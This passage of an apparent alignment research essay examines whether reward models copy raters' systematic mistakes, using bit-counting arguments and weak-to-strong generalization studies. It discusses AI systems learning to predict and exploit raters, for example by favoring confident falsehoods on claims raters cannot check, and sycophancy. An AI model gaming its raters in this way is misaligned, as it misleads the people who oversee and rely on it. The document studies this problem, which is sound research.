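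Kohli also estimated that ten human raters were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which suggests that people share fewer errors than models do. The comparison probably understates the errors people share, because the study treated the majority view of the same raters as correct. A mistake that most of them made would therefore count as the right answer.

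More accurate AI raters do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models on pairs of answers with trusted labels. Ten raters, made by running five small open-weight models with two different prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent raters would. By these figures, when one of them gets a pair wrong, each of the others has roughly a 60% chance of getting it wrong too.

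On a second dataset, about safety, the three models averaged 71% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60 and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Hard cases alone did not seem to explain the shared errors, because adjusting for difficulty on the first dataset left the correlation among leading models almost unchanged. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they found that weaker models made different mistakes. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of raters, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

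Panels of AI raters still have some value. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 versions of AI judges to label product data for online shops. Together they amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each of its members. Pooling removes much of the random error, but it is dangerous to treat agreement among the judges as proof that they are right. Hossain and colleagues describe a common practice of keeping a training example only if enough AI judges agree on it. This filter removes many examples with random mistakes, but examples with a mistake the judges share pass easily.

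### Can a network learn from mostly wrong labels?

Zack Davis, who writes about AI alignment, asked why biased ratings would cause a disaster rather than a small loss of performance. He pointed out that neural networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits from training data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. A commenter replied that the standard answer was Yudkowsky's point about systematic errors, but Davis said he didn't think he properly understood that point yet.

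*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) added images with random labels to the correctly labeled ones in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. With 100 random labels for each clean one, only about 11 labels in every 101 were right, because a random label is right one time in ten. A network trained on this data still recognized over 90% of new digits. This is possible because the prediction that minimizes the loss gives the right digit a probability of 11/101, or 10.9%, and each of the others 9.9%, so the network's top choice is right even though its confidence is very low.

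Rolnick and colleagues similarly explain that random wrong labels push the network in different directions. These pushes roughly cancel, so they weaken the push toward the right answer without changing its direction. The network therefore needs more data. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 noisy labels per clean label, and about 10,000 with 50.

They also tried structured noise, which sounds closer to biased raters. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, they made some wrong digits more common than others, including the ones a network most often confuses with the right digit. Performance stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. However, the wrong label could depend only on which digit the image showed, not on anything else in the image.

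Suppose instead that one 7 in twenty has a bar across its stem, and raters label every barred 7 as a 2. A network can detect the bar, so the network with the lowest loss will read a barred 7 as a 2, even though 95% of the labels on sevens are right. More labels will only make it more confident. For a network to learn the right answers from noisy labels, the correct label has to be the most common one in every class of cases the network can distinguish, not just across the dataset. In the running example, 99% of all the labels are right, but none of the labels on uncheckable pairs are.

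Stopping training early offers some protection against random mistakes. Priebe and colleagues cite research in which correct labels dominated early training and the network fitted wrong labels only later. A network has to memorize random mistakes one by one, but it can learn all the barred sevens with one simple rule, so stopping early would probably help much less with them.

Davis was right about average performance. If each digit is equally common, one image in 200 is a barred seven, and a network that misreads all of them can still be right 99.5% of the time. The error rate stays that low only while such cases remain rare, and training a policy to score well can make them much more common.

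Whether the network learns the raters' mistake also depends on its ability to detect the bar. A network too weak to detect it would treat the wrong labels as noise and classify all the sevens correctly.

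## How systematic mistakes favor predicting the rater

A network that can detect the bar reads a barred 7 as a 2 because that reading lowers its loss. A reward model that can detect which claims raters are unable to check is in the same position. The argument that training will then favor the rater function over the intended function has five premises:

1. Every label comes from the rater.
2. Where the intended function and the rater function agree, the labels do not tell them apart. Where they differ, the labels count against the intended function.
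3. The rater's mistakes follow a short rule.
4. The model can represent that rule.
5. Training selects for lower loss.

In item 20 of the list he published through MIRI, Yudkowsky calls raters' errors "regular, compactly describable, predictable" and concludes that the best predictive explanation of their answers must predict the errors too. He adds that an AI system that perfectly learned and maximized the rewards people assign would kill them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth points out that this last claim concerns a system that already optimizes hard for ratings, which leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system.

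Christiano and colleagues write that training in some sense "requires zero systematic error" in the data for the honest reporter to reach as low a loss as the human simulator.

### Why the evidence runs one way

The first premise determines what a bias in the learned reward can mean. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if a program checks outputs directly, for instance by running unit tests, a reward that favors bad outputs means that someone specified the check wrongly. If a model learns the reward from people's preferences, a systematic bias in the reward reflects those preferences. The paper analyzes the reward that best fits a whole population, leaving aside limited data and model capacity, so a larger dataset or network would not remove the bias.

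*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* traces how biased labels lead to biased scores in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rested raters would split evenly between two answers, but tired raters pick the more soothing one 60% of the time. A model that fits the tired raters' labels exactly must score that answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher than the other. If tiredness has the same effect across a whole class of prompts, the soothing style gains about 0.4 points on all of them.

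In the running example, a model that scores accuracy and a model that predicts the rater both fit the 99,000 pairs that the rater judges correctly, but only the model that predicts the rater fits the other 1,000. Another 100,000 comparisons of the same kind would increase its advantage to 2,000 pairs.

Yudkowsky explains why a concept built around strawberries cannot predict the watcher's labels better than one built around the button she presses. A strawberry's shape is one of the things that make her press the button, so the button concept already takes strawberries into account, while the strawberry concept leaves out everything that happens between the strawberry and the button. Suppose the watcher slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Neither strawberries nor her psychology explains that label, but a model that predicts button presses can learn that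 they are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor.

Labels can favor the human simulator over the intended function without being mistaken. Christiano and colleagues note that if a model is trained to predict people's answers, any arbitrariness in those answers also gives the human simulator a lower loss. The same is true of preference labels if raters habitually pick the longer of two equally good answers.

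The advantage requires an accurate model of the rater. A crude model that expected raters to believe every confident answer would mispredict them whenever they checked the claim and rejected it. In the dialogue with Wentworth, Tyre raised a related doubt that early in training, a system has no clear picture of the rating process and may first learn an easier lesson, such as "don't hurt the humans". Tyre allowed that in the limit every training signal is either neutral or evidence for "conform to the rating process", but was still not convinced that the earlier lessons would disappear completely.

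### What the mistakes cost in bits

Whether 1,000 mistakes are worth learning depends on how much the model has to add to predict them. Both the improvement in prediction and the size of the addition can be measured in bits. A label that the model predicted with probability p has a loss of −log₂ p bits, which is the same training loss in different units. The loss is 1 bit for a coin-flip guess and 6.6 bits for a 99% prediction that turns out wrong. A rule's length is the number of bits it takes to write down. If each extra bit halves a function's starting probability, a learner should add a rule once it reduces the loss on the labels by more bits than the rule's length. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from a real network.

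The accuracy model cannot predict the mistakes, so the best it can do is treat them as random noise and give its preferred answer a 99% chance in every pair. The 1,000 wrong labels then cost 6.64 bits each and the 99,000 right ones 0.0145 bits each, about 8,080 bits in all. In general the cost is N × H(ε), where N is the number of comparisons, ε is the error rate, and

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

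Memorizing the mistakes doesn't help, because specifying which 1,000 of the 100,000 pairs are exceptions takes about 8,070 bits and saves only about 8,080. Only a rule shorter than that list can help. Suppose it takes 100 bits to add "where the rater can't check the claim, she picks the more confident answer" to a model that already represents accuracy, confidence and what raters can check. That rule saves the same 8,080 bits, or 0.081 bits per comparison on average. It therefore saves more bits than it takes once the dataset has more than about 1,240 comparisons, of which only about 12 are mistakes.

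Less consistent raters slow this down without stopping it.

| Raters' behavior | Cost of 100,000 labels if the model treats mistakes as noise | Cost with the rule (excluding the rule itself) | A 100-bit rule pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on every uncheckable pair, right on the rest | 8,080 bits | 0 bits | 1,240 comparisons |
| Wrong on 70% of uncheckable pairs, right on the rest | 6,020 bits | 880 bits | 1,950 comparisons |
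| As in the first row, but a random slip reverses 20% of all choices | 73,380 bits | 72,190 bits | 8,450 comparisons |

The second row shows that, with real raters, not every case counts against the intended function. Three in ten of the uncheckable pairs have a label that agrees with the accuracy model, and each of these labels favors that model by 1.7 bits. But each label that names the falsehood favors the rater function by 6.6 bits, so an uncheckable pair still favors the rater function by about 4.1 bits on average.

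The third row is probably closest to practice, since raters with that slip rate agree on 68% of pairs, between the two agreement rates that Banerjee and colleagues found. Random slips make each systematic mistake less surprising, so the rule saves only about 1,180 bits instead of 8,080. The rule is still favored, but it needs nearly seven times as much data to become so.

The same calculation applies to Yudkowsky's banana peel example. A single slip adds perhaps ten or twenty bits to the strawberry concept's prediction loss, which is unlikely to justify learning a rule about fruit on the floor. If the watcher slipped every week, the rule would be worth learning.

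### The pull on a single feature

Gradient descent adds up the forces that the labels exert, each equal to one minus the label's predicted probability. It doesn't measure the length of rules, but in the running example it also leads the model to learn the rater's mistake.

Suppose the accuracy model has one confidence setting that multiplies every score gap. When the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 99%, each of the 99,000 right labels pushes the setting up with a force of 0.01, and each of the 1,000 wrong labels pushes it down with a force of 0.99. Both forces total 990, so the setting stays where it is.

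If the model also has a parameter for being the more confident answer in an uncheckable pair, only the 1,000 wrong labels affect it, because the feature doesn't occur in the other 99,000 pairs. The wrong labels push the parameter up with a total force of 990. A 99% prediction corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points, so adding 4.6 points to the confident answer cancels the accuracy score. At 9.2 points, the model gives the rater's choice a 99% chance, and the force has fallen to 10. The wrong labels then barely limit the confidence setting, so the model also becomes surer about the 99,000 pairs it already had right.

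Training adds no weight to a feature that is unrelated to the raters' mistakes. Suppose the less accurate answer is the longer one in 10,000 pairs, and raters wrongly pick it in 100 of them, the same 1% error rate as overall. The 100 wrong labels push the model toward favoring length with a total force of 99, and the 9,900 correct labels push against it with the same force, so the two cancel.

Many methods account for human error with a single confidence setting, a "rationality" parameter that is the same in every case. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that this is inadequate for real feedback, where biases and context shape people's choices in structured ways. In the example, the setting comes out at 99% but explains none of the 1,000 mistakes.

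### When the rule is long or out of reach

Raters may have many small quirks and no large one. Suppose the 1,000 mistakes come from 200 unrelated habits that cause five mistakes each. At a 1% error rate, a model saves about 6.6 bits for each mistake it learns to predict. A rule for one habit would then save only 33 bits, so if the rule takes 100 bits to describe, the habit must cause about 15 mistakes before the rule is worth learning. With ten times as many labels, each habit causes 50 mistakes and its rule saves about 330 bits, so all 200 rules become worth learning. Whether raters' mistakes count as following a short rule therefore depends partly on how much data the developers collect.

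Some real mistakes are easy to describe, such as the crowdworkers' tendency to favor an authoritative tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined the data used to train preference models and found that biasing features were noticeably unbalanced between the answers people chose and the ones they rejected.

A model that cannot represent the rater's rule may still learn a cruder one. Suppose the model can detect confidence but not whether a rater can check a claim, and that in 9,000 of the checkable pairs the false answer is more confident and the rater always rejects it. The 1,000 mistakes push the model's confidence parameter up with a force of 990, while these 9,000 pairs push it down with a force of only 90, so it grows until the model gives the accurate answer a 90% chance in all 10,000 pairs. The model then gives some credit for confidence on claims that raters check, although the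 raters give none.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found something similar by comparing trained preference models with people on pairs of answers that isolated one biasing feature at a time. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The features had a correlation of 0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models relied on features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. A model can therefore depart from the intended function because of its labels and still predict the rater poorly.

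Designers can restrict what a reward model represents. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) studies reward models that score answers by a rubric, a fixed list of qualities, and argues that such a model has less capacity to learn a bias that the rubric leaves out. It can still learn a bias that the rubric includes. In one test, Google's language model Gemma chose between answers under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the rubric model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because the model used a rubric, developers could see that weight and change it.

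Yudkowsky warned that a limit of this kind may not last. A system that understands strawberries but not the watcher's psychology will learn the strawberry concept, and its developers may see nothing wrong. The better-fitting concept becomes available only when the system can model her, possibly long after they tested it. Forbidding the system to use a model of the watcher might not work either, because it could learn to rely on properties of the strawberry so complicated that they contain an implicit model of how she reacts. He did not think the problem was impossible, and suggested that a learning algorithm might recognize when a concept had started to absorb facts that belong further along the chain.

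### How many mistakes training can tolerate

A single systematic mistake gives the rater function a better fit, but the intended function may start with an advantage. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares training to Bayesian inference. Selection by the training signal corresponds to the evidence, and everything else that influences the outcome, including a preference for simple or fast functions, corresponds to the prior. The post recommends thinking of the trained system as a sample from the posterior, so the best-fitting candidate is not always the one that training produces.

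Christiano and colleagues use the same idea to justify setting human mistakes aside. They argue that a training method that favored the honest reporter on perfect data would also find it on very slightly imperfect data. They call the amount of imperfection the method could tolerate its margin of error, and think it is hard to tell whether mistakes will be an obstacle before knowing how large that margin is. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable, because the dataset would probably contain no mistakes. A method that needed a billion examples would need an error rate of around one in a billion. They thought even that might be achievable, by taking extreme care only with the cases that most affected the outcome.

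They also saw a problem with relying on small datasets. Letting the reporter reuse the predictor's parameters would make it learn faster, but it might also favor the human simulator, because the predictor already contains a model of people. They expected the honest reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where it is complex compared with the predictor.

This margin can be measured in bits. Suppose the rule behind the rater's mistakes takes 100 bits to describe, so the intended function is 100 bits simpler than the rater function. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, at least nine mistakes must follow the rule to overcome that advantage. In a dataset of a million labels, six are enough, because each mistake needs more bits to encode when mistakes are rarer. The error rate at which the rater function becomes favored falls from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 170,000. An error rate that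 does no harm in a small dataset can therefore favor the rater function in a large one.

This argument assumes that training trades off fit against simplicity in roughly this way, which only experiments can establish. Yudkowsky himself argues in item 16 of the MIRI list that training hard on an exact loss does not by itself create a system that keeps pursuing that loss in new conditions. His example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making that an explicit human goal.

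### The intended function with an exception

Besides the intended function and the rater function, a model could learn a hybrid. Suppose all 1,000 uncheckable pairs in the running example are about town archives. The hybrid could score confidence on questions about town archives and accuracy on all others. It would predict all 100,000 labels correctly, so its training loss would be as low as the rater function's.

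The rater function and the hybrid differ on subjects that were not in training. Suppose a user asks about the results of an unpublished drug trial, which the rater could not check. The rater function favors the confident answer, and the hybrid favors the accurate one. Both give the same wrong answer about the town bridge, but the hybrid's mistakes are limited to one subject. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that very similar or even identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

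The hybrid is the most serious objection to the usual argument. The five premises show that a function which reproduces the training mistakes will beat one that doesn't, but not that the winner must be a general model of the rater. The earlier post, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, allows for a hybrid. It argues that if the reward is flawed, the motivations developers intended cannot earn the highest reward on their own, but could survive alongside less influential, unintended motivations that earn the reward they miss.

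Which of the two functions training finds depends largely on how varied the mistakes are. Suppose each exception for a single subject takes 100 bits, and a general rule about what the rater can check takes 300. The hybrid needs fewer bits if the mistakes are all on one subject, but if they span 20 subjects, its exceptions take 2,000 bits, far more than the general rule. The general rule also applies immediately to a twenty-first subject, whereas the hybrid mispredicts those labels until it learns another exception.

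A main reason the behavioral selection post gives for not expecting highly piecemeal motivations is that whenever the system has no tailored habit for a situation, training strengthens whatever general motivation performs well there. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model of such competition, finds that a pattern which transfers across training environments can overtake skills that work only locally, once the environments are diverse enough. But the post also considers it highly plausible that developers use only a handful of kinds of reward, so a few specific habits could be enough. Such habits may also run faster than reasoning about the rater each time.

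### Separating the preference from the mistake

A different hybrid would score quality in one part of the model, represent the rater's bias in another, and add the two to predict the label. Developers could then remove the bias part before using the quality scores to train a policy.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that assumes people may have false beliefs about what actions lead to, and infers those beliefs together with the reward. It also cites a 2021 result that human irrationality can help in inferring what people want, if the model of that irrationality is correct.

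That condition is hard to meet, because the labels determine only the sum of the two parts. In an earlier example, a rater scored a false answer 0.7 points above a true one, because it was 0.5 worse in quality but her liking for confidence added 1.2. Her labels would be the same if the false answer were 0.7 better in quality and she had no bias. Telling these cases apart requires information about the answers or the rater that the labels do not contain.

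Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent's behavior alone does not determine a unique split into what it wants and how it plans. Neither observing the agent in more environments nor applying a reasonable preference for simple explanations resolves the ambiguity. A preference for simplicity fails to distinguish the true split from others that would lead to high regret, meaning much worse outcomes for the agent than if it acted on its real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one must add simple "normative" assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

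Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, notes the same lack of guidance on how to separate the "good" part of human decisions from the "bad" part. He recommends that research on inferring goals pay particular attention to modeling mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reports that adjusting for bias improved the learned rewards even when biases were detected imperfectly, though someone must still decide which patterns count as biases.

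### Idealized preferences

Idealized preferences can be as hard to learn as an outside standard such as accuracy, even though they start from what the rater herself cares about. They differ from her approval only where more information or better reasoning would change her mind, and in those cases her label records what she thought without it. After a day in the town archive, the rater would pick the cautious answer about the bridge, but she labeled the confident one as better. If a day of research would reverse all 1,000 of her uncheckable choices, idealized preferences mispredict the same 1,000 labels as accuracy does, and the same force of 990 pulls the model away from idealized preferences. Developers could send her to the archive before she labels, but the new labels would still record her approval, even if it was better informed.

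Wentworth gave everyday examples of how far such judgments can depart from what people would want on reflection. Someone may spend 95% of a day at a theme park standing in line, yet the lines may make up only 30% of their memory of it. As he recalled the research on well-being, people underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness and overestimate the lasting effect of a crippling injury. A commenter on the dialogue suggested that most people, if asked for the highest cost they would accept to save one child dying of leukemia, would say it was infinite, because any other answer sounds callous. A model trained on these answers would fit them best by predicting what people actually say.

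Tyre wondered whether a trillion examples of happy situations might still specify the concept of happiness well enough. Wentworth expected a capable system to form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels, but he was concerned about whether it would pursue that concept or the ratings. A model could thus fully represent a rater's idealized preferences and still learn to score answers by her actual approval.

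The intended function might be simpler than the rater function when it is something like "which answer is accurate", but idealized preferences may not be. Item 24 of the MIRI list rejects building a system that wants exactly what people would want after reflection, on the grounds that human values are too complicated to teach on a first try. If that is right, idealized preferences would be more complex than the rater function and also fit the ratings less well.

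Another question is which of the rater's judgments to treat as mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* raises the moral dilemma of what it means to recover someone's true preference when it differs from the one they expressed. In the town bridge example, the rater would probably welcome the correction. But if she prefers a comforting answer about an illness, and would still prefer it after a day of reading medical journals, it is much less clear that she has made a mistake.

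## Whether trained models do copy their raters' mistakes

The argument's fifth premise, that training selects for lower loss, is a claim about real networks, so experiments can test it. Training starts from one network, changes it in small steps and then stops, rather than comparing finished models and picking the one with the lowest loss. In the running example, the network may still be scoring accuracy when training stops.

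### Why training might stop short of the rater function

Networks tend to learn broad regularities before exceptions, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a reward model has only two parameters, both starting at zero. One adds to the score of the more accurate answer in every pair, and the other adds to the score of the more confident answer in the 1,000 uncheckable pairs. At first the model gives every choice a 50% chance, so each label pushes with a force of 0.5. The accuracy parameter is pushed up by 99,000 labels and down by 1,000, for a net force of 49,000. The force on the confidence parameter is only 500.

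If training follows these forces in small steps, the model soon gives the accurate answer a 90% chance in the pairs that the rater can check. It still strongly prefers the accurate answer in the uncheckable pairs, although every label there favors the confident falsehood. It needs about 60 times as many steps before it starts to prefer the falsehood. Training can therefore produce a model that scores accuracy for a long time before it produces one that copies the rater's mistakes.

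Developers often fine-tune for only a few passes over a limited set of labels, so training may end during that stage. Such a set may also contain too few mistakes of one kind to make the rule behind them worth learning.

Pretraining can shorten or lengthen the stage. A language model that has read a large part of the web may already represent whether an answer is accurate, in which case fine-tuning only has to connect that feature to the score. The strength of a feature affects both how large each parameter update is and how much a given update changes the score, so a feature that is eight times as strong moves the score 64 times as fast. The 60-fold delay assumes that the network represents both features equally strongly. If it represented "confident, and the rater can't check" eight times as strongly as accuracy, it would prefer the falsehood before it was 90% sure of the accurate answer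 in the other pairs.

Scale can undo each of these protections. Longer training can continue past the delay, and more labels contain more examples of each kind of mistake. A larger model may represent accuracy better, but it may also represent human judgment better, since people wrote most of its training text. We can't tell from the calculation which effect is stronger in a real network.

### Strong students of weak supervisors

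Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether models copy their raters' mistakes in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human rater. They fine-tuned the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and called that result the ceiling. All the language models came from the GPT-4 family. The tasks were 22 text-classification datasets, chess puzzles and the preference data OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models.

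Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the gap in accuracy between the supervisor and a ceiling model trained on correct labels. In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor classified 56.6% of the images correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or 41.5%.

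Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. In text classification, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but more than 40% when they were only slightly stronger than their supervisors. On the preference data, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The argument is about preference data, so the text classification results are less reassuring than they might seem.

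A low share does not prove copying, because a student could make new mistakes of its own, so Burns and colleagues measured how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer. The agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the students were copying some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10% of the examples.

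The students also tended to copy their supervisors' mistakes late in training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen every label once. Stopping at the best moment raised the recovered share by about 5 percentage points on the preference data and 15 in text classification, although the researchers needed correct labels to find that moment. The two-parameter calculation predicts this order, which also fits the argument about the long run. Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data, plain training on the supervisor's labels would end in perfect imitation.

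But they also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to fit them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. The argument's premise that the mistakes follow a rule the student can easily represent may therefore not have held in these experiments.

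It is doubtful that this carries over to human raters. A model trained on human writing learns a lot about what people believe, including what they get wrong, whereas the students' pretraining taught them nothing about how a small language model errs. Burns and colleagues list this as a major difference between their experiment and the problem it is meant to model, and say it may make their results look too good. They also suspect that the text tasks were unusually easy, because the students had probably met similar questions and answers in pretraining. The photograph experiment avoids this problem, since its students had never seen a classification label.

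### When the mistakes are easy to predict

Burns and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled how predictable the supervisor's mistakes were. In one, they trained linear classifiers on the features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only the first part of the feature list, while the student could use all of it and so could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

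Then they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they combined the two kinds by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor was without the flips. Training had removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones, as the argument predicts.

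The same pattern appeared with language models. The researchers made several sets of labels with the same error rate but put the mistakes on different examples. When the wrong labels were on the longest examples, the student learned the mistakes much faster than it learned those of a real supervisor. When they were on random examples, the student often kept improving until training ended.

In the most extreme version, they added to every prompt a sentence giving the supervisor's verdict and asking what the student thought. The student could predict its training labels by repeating the verdict, and it recovered 0.2% of the performance gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. This is the best evidence in the paper for the fifth premise. The students still had whatever knowledge had let them outperform the supervisor on the original tasks, but being able to copy the verdict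 was enough to stop them from using it.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a more exact theoretical account of which mistakes a student inherits, for students that learn linearly from a fixed set of features. In the main case, the student's squared error is the error it would make on perfect labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that its features can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but a student of one set ends up with an error of 3 and a student of the other with an error of 6. The student does badly when the supervisors' largest mistakes are of a kind it can represent.

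*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear regression with very many features. The student copies the teacher's error one-to-one in the directions it learns and suppresses the teacher's noise in the others. Neither analysis covers language models whose features change during fine-tuning, but both support the fourth premise, that only mistakes the model can represent cause this kind of damage. More capable models can represent more of these mistakes.

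Li and Cai also prove that, without some correct labels, it can be impossible to tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and students. In one, training on a supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3, and in the other, it raises the error by 1. No amount of other data distinguishes the two. Comparing the supervisors doesn't help, because it shows how their errors differ but not the error they share.

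Another test uses supervisors that have learned a misleading association. In a standard collection of bird photographs, water birds appear over water and land birds over land in all but 5% of the training photographs. A weak model trained on such photographs tends to rely on the background. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) prove for a regression problem that a student trained on enough of the weak model's labels will outperform it if exceptions are equally common in both models' training data. If the proportions differ, the student's advantage can disappear even with unlimited labels.

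The researchers tested this on four image datasets with pretrained vision models, retraining only the final layer. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, students did better than it on equally skewed photographs, but their advantage shrank as the researchers added more exceptions, even though this made the data more balanced. A plausible explanation is that the supervisor gets the exceptions wrong, so adding more of them adds more systematic mistakes to the labels. If so, collecting more hard cases would also add systematic mistakes to human labels unless the raters became better at judging them.

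Copying also depends on the training loss. *ErrOPD* (2026) studied language models ("students") that learn by matching the output probabilities of another model (the "teacher"). The researchers gave the teacher a rare habit of cutting lists short after the seventh item, which it did in 2.25% of test samples. Forward KL divergence penalizes a student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher does, and after 84 steps, students trained with it cut lists short in about 1.5% of samples. Reverse KL divergence penalizes a student mainly for doing things that the teacher rarely does, so omitting a rare habit adds little to its loss. None of the 6,400 samples from students trained with reverse KL contained the error.

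Like forward KL, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model gives every choice the probability that raters give it, so reward models use the kind of loss that transferred the habit. But the argument depends on the loss, and a different way of fitting the same teacher can fail to transfer a mistake. The habit was also rare, and the students trained only briefly.

Stopping training early does not fully avoid the problem either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes training a strong model on weak labels for only a few passes, and proves that, within its framework, this does not converge on the true function as data accumulates, because the bias in the labels remains. Burns and colleagues found that early stopping can give a better model than full training, but it can do so without giving the intended one.

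### Pretrained concepts as a head start

If fine-tuning mostly connects existing concepts to an output, a student's advantage should depend on what it had already learned. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested this with publicly available models. It paired each of four small supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) and trained the twelve pairs on 15 of the text tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. The paper proposes that the two models in a pair have learned different things, so the student can combine the supervisor's knowledge with its own. This would explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is right only 70% of the time. The less similar the student's and supervisor's mistakes were before training, the more the student gained.

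This suggests that human raters may be a harder case. The models in these pairs made different mistakes, which helped the students. A language model that has learned common human misconceptions from its training text would share many of its raters' mistakes from the start, and labels that repeat those mistakes would reinforce them.

Making the relevant concept more salient to the model also helps. Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned their students to produce the text of the preference dataset, without telling them which answers people had preferred. This raised the share of the gap that students recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling models had received the same preparation. Together with ideal early stopping, it brought the share on the preference data to 30–40%. How much a reward model copies its raters' mistakes therefore depends partly on choices developers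 make before training it on the labels.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical version of the head start. They describe a prompt and its answer as a list of d numbers. The feature that determines the reward for a task is one direction in that space. From its pretraining, the strong model already knows a smaller region, of s dimensions, that contains the direction. The number of examples it needs to find it grows roughly as s^(3/2) and does not depend on d. The weak model, which learns the task from correct labels, needs roughly

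d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2)

examples, where p measures how deeply the feature is hidden. With d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, that is about 1,000 examples for the strong model and 10 billion for the weak one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem shows how a strong model could learn the intended feature from few labels, well before it learned much about the labeler. It does not show that the strong model escapes the labeler's mistakes. It assumes the weak model is already nearly right, with an error of at most about 10% in this example, and the weak model's errors limit the accuracy guaranteed for the strong model. Awano and Suzuki checked the result with synthetic data on two-layer networks, which are much simpler than a language model.

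The concept a pretrained model reaches most easily may also be the wrong one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) examined methods that look for a model's own distinction between true and false statements without correct labels for the task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, and added an irrelevant feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair: agreement from a character in the prompt, extra punctuation, or a different tense.

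The methods did worst with the features most prominent in the model, and a character's agreement was the most prominent of the three. On a set of political statements, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when prompted for factual correctness. Methods that learned from easy labeled examples also had trouble, and none of the techniques tested was reliable.

These experiments involve no rater, so they don't show a model copying one. But they show that pretraining doesn't guarantee truth will be easier to learn than other features. A feature such as "someone in the prompt agrees with this" is similar to "a rater would approve of this". If a model represents the first feature more strongly than truth, pretraining could speed up learning the rater function instead of delaying it.

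### Reward models trained on preferences

Few of these experiments used reward models, and the ones that did gave the least encouraging results. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the weak-to-strong setup with reward models, using open models from Meta and Alibaba. A supervisor with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned from human or other trusted preference labels, then labeled new pairs for a student with 8 billion. The researchers tested each student on the dataset it had learned from and on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

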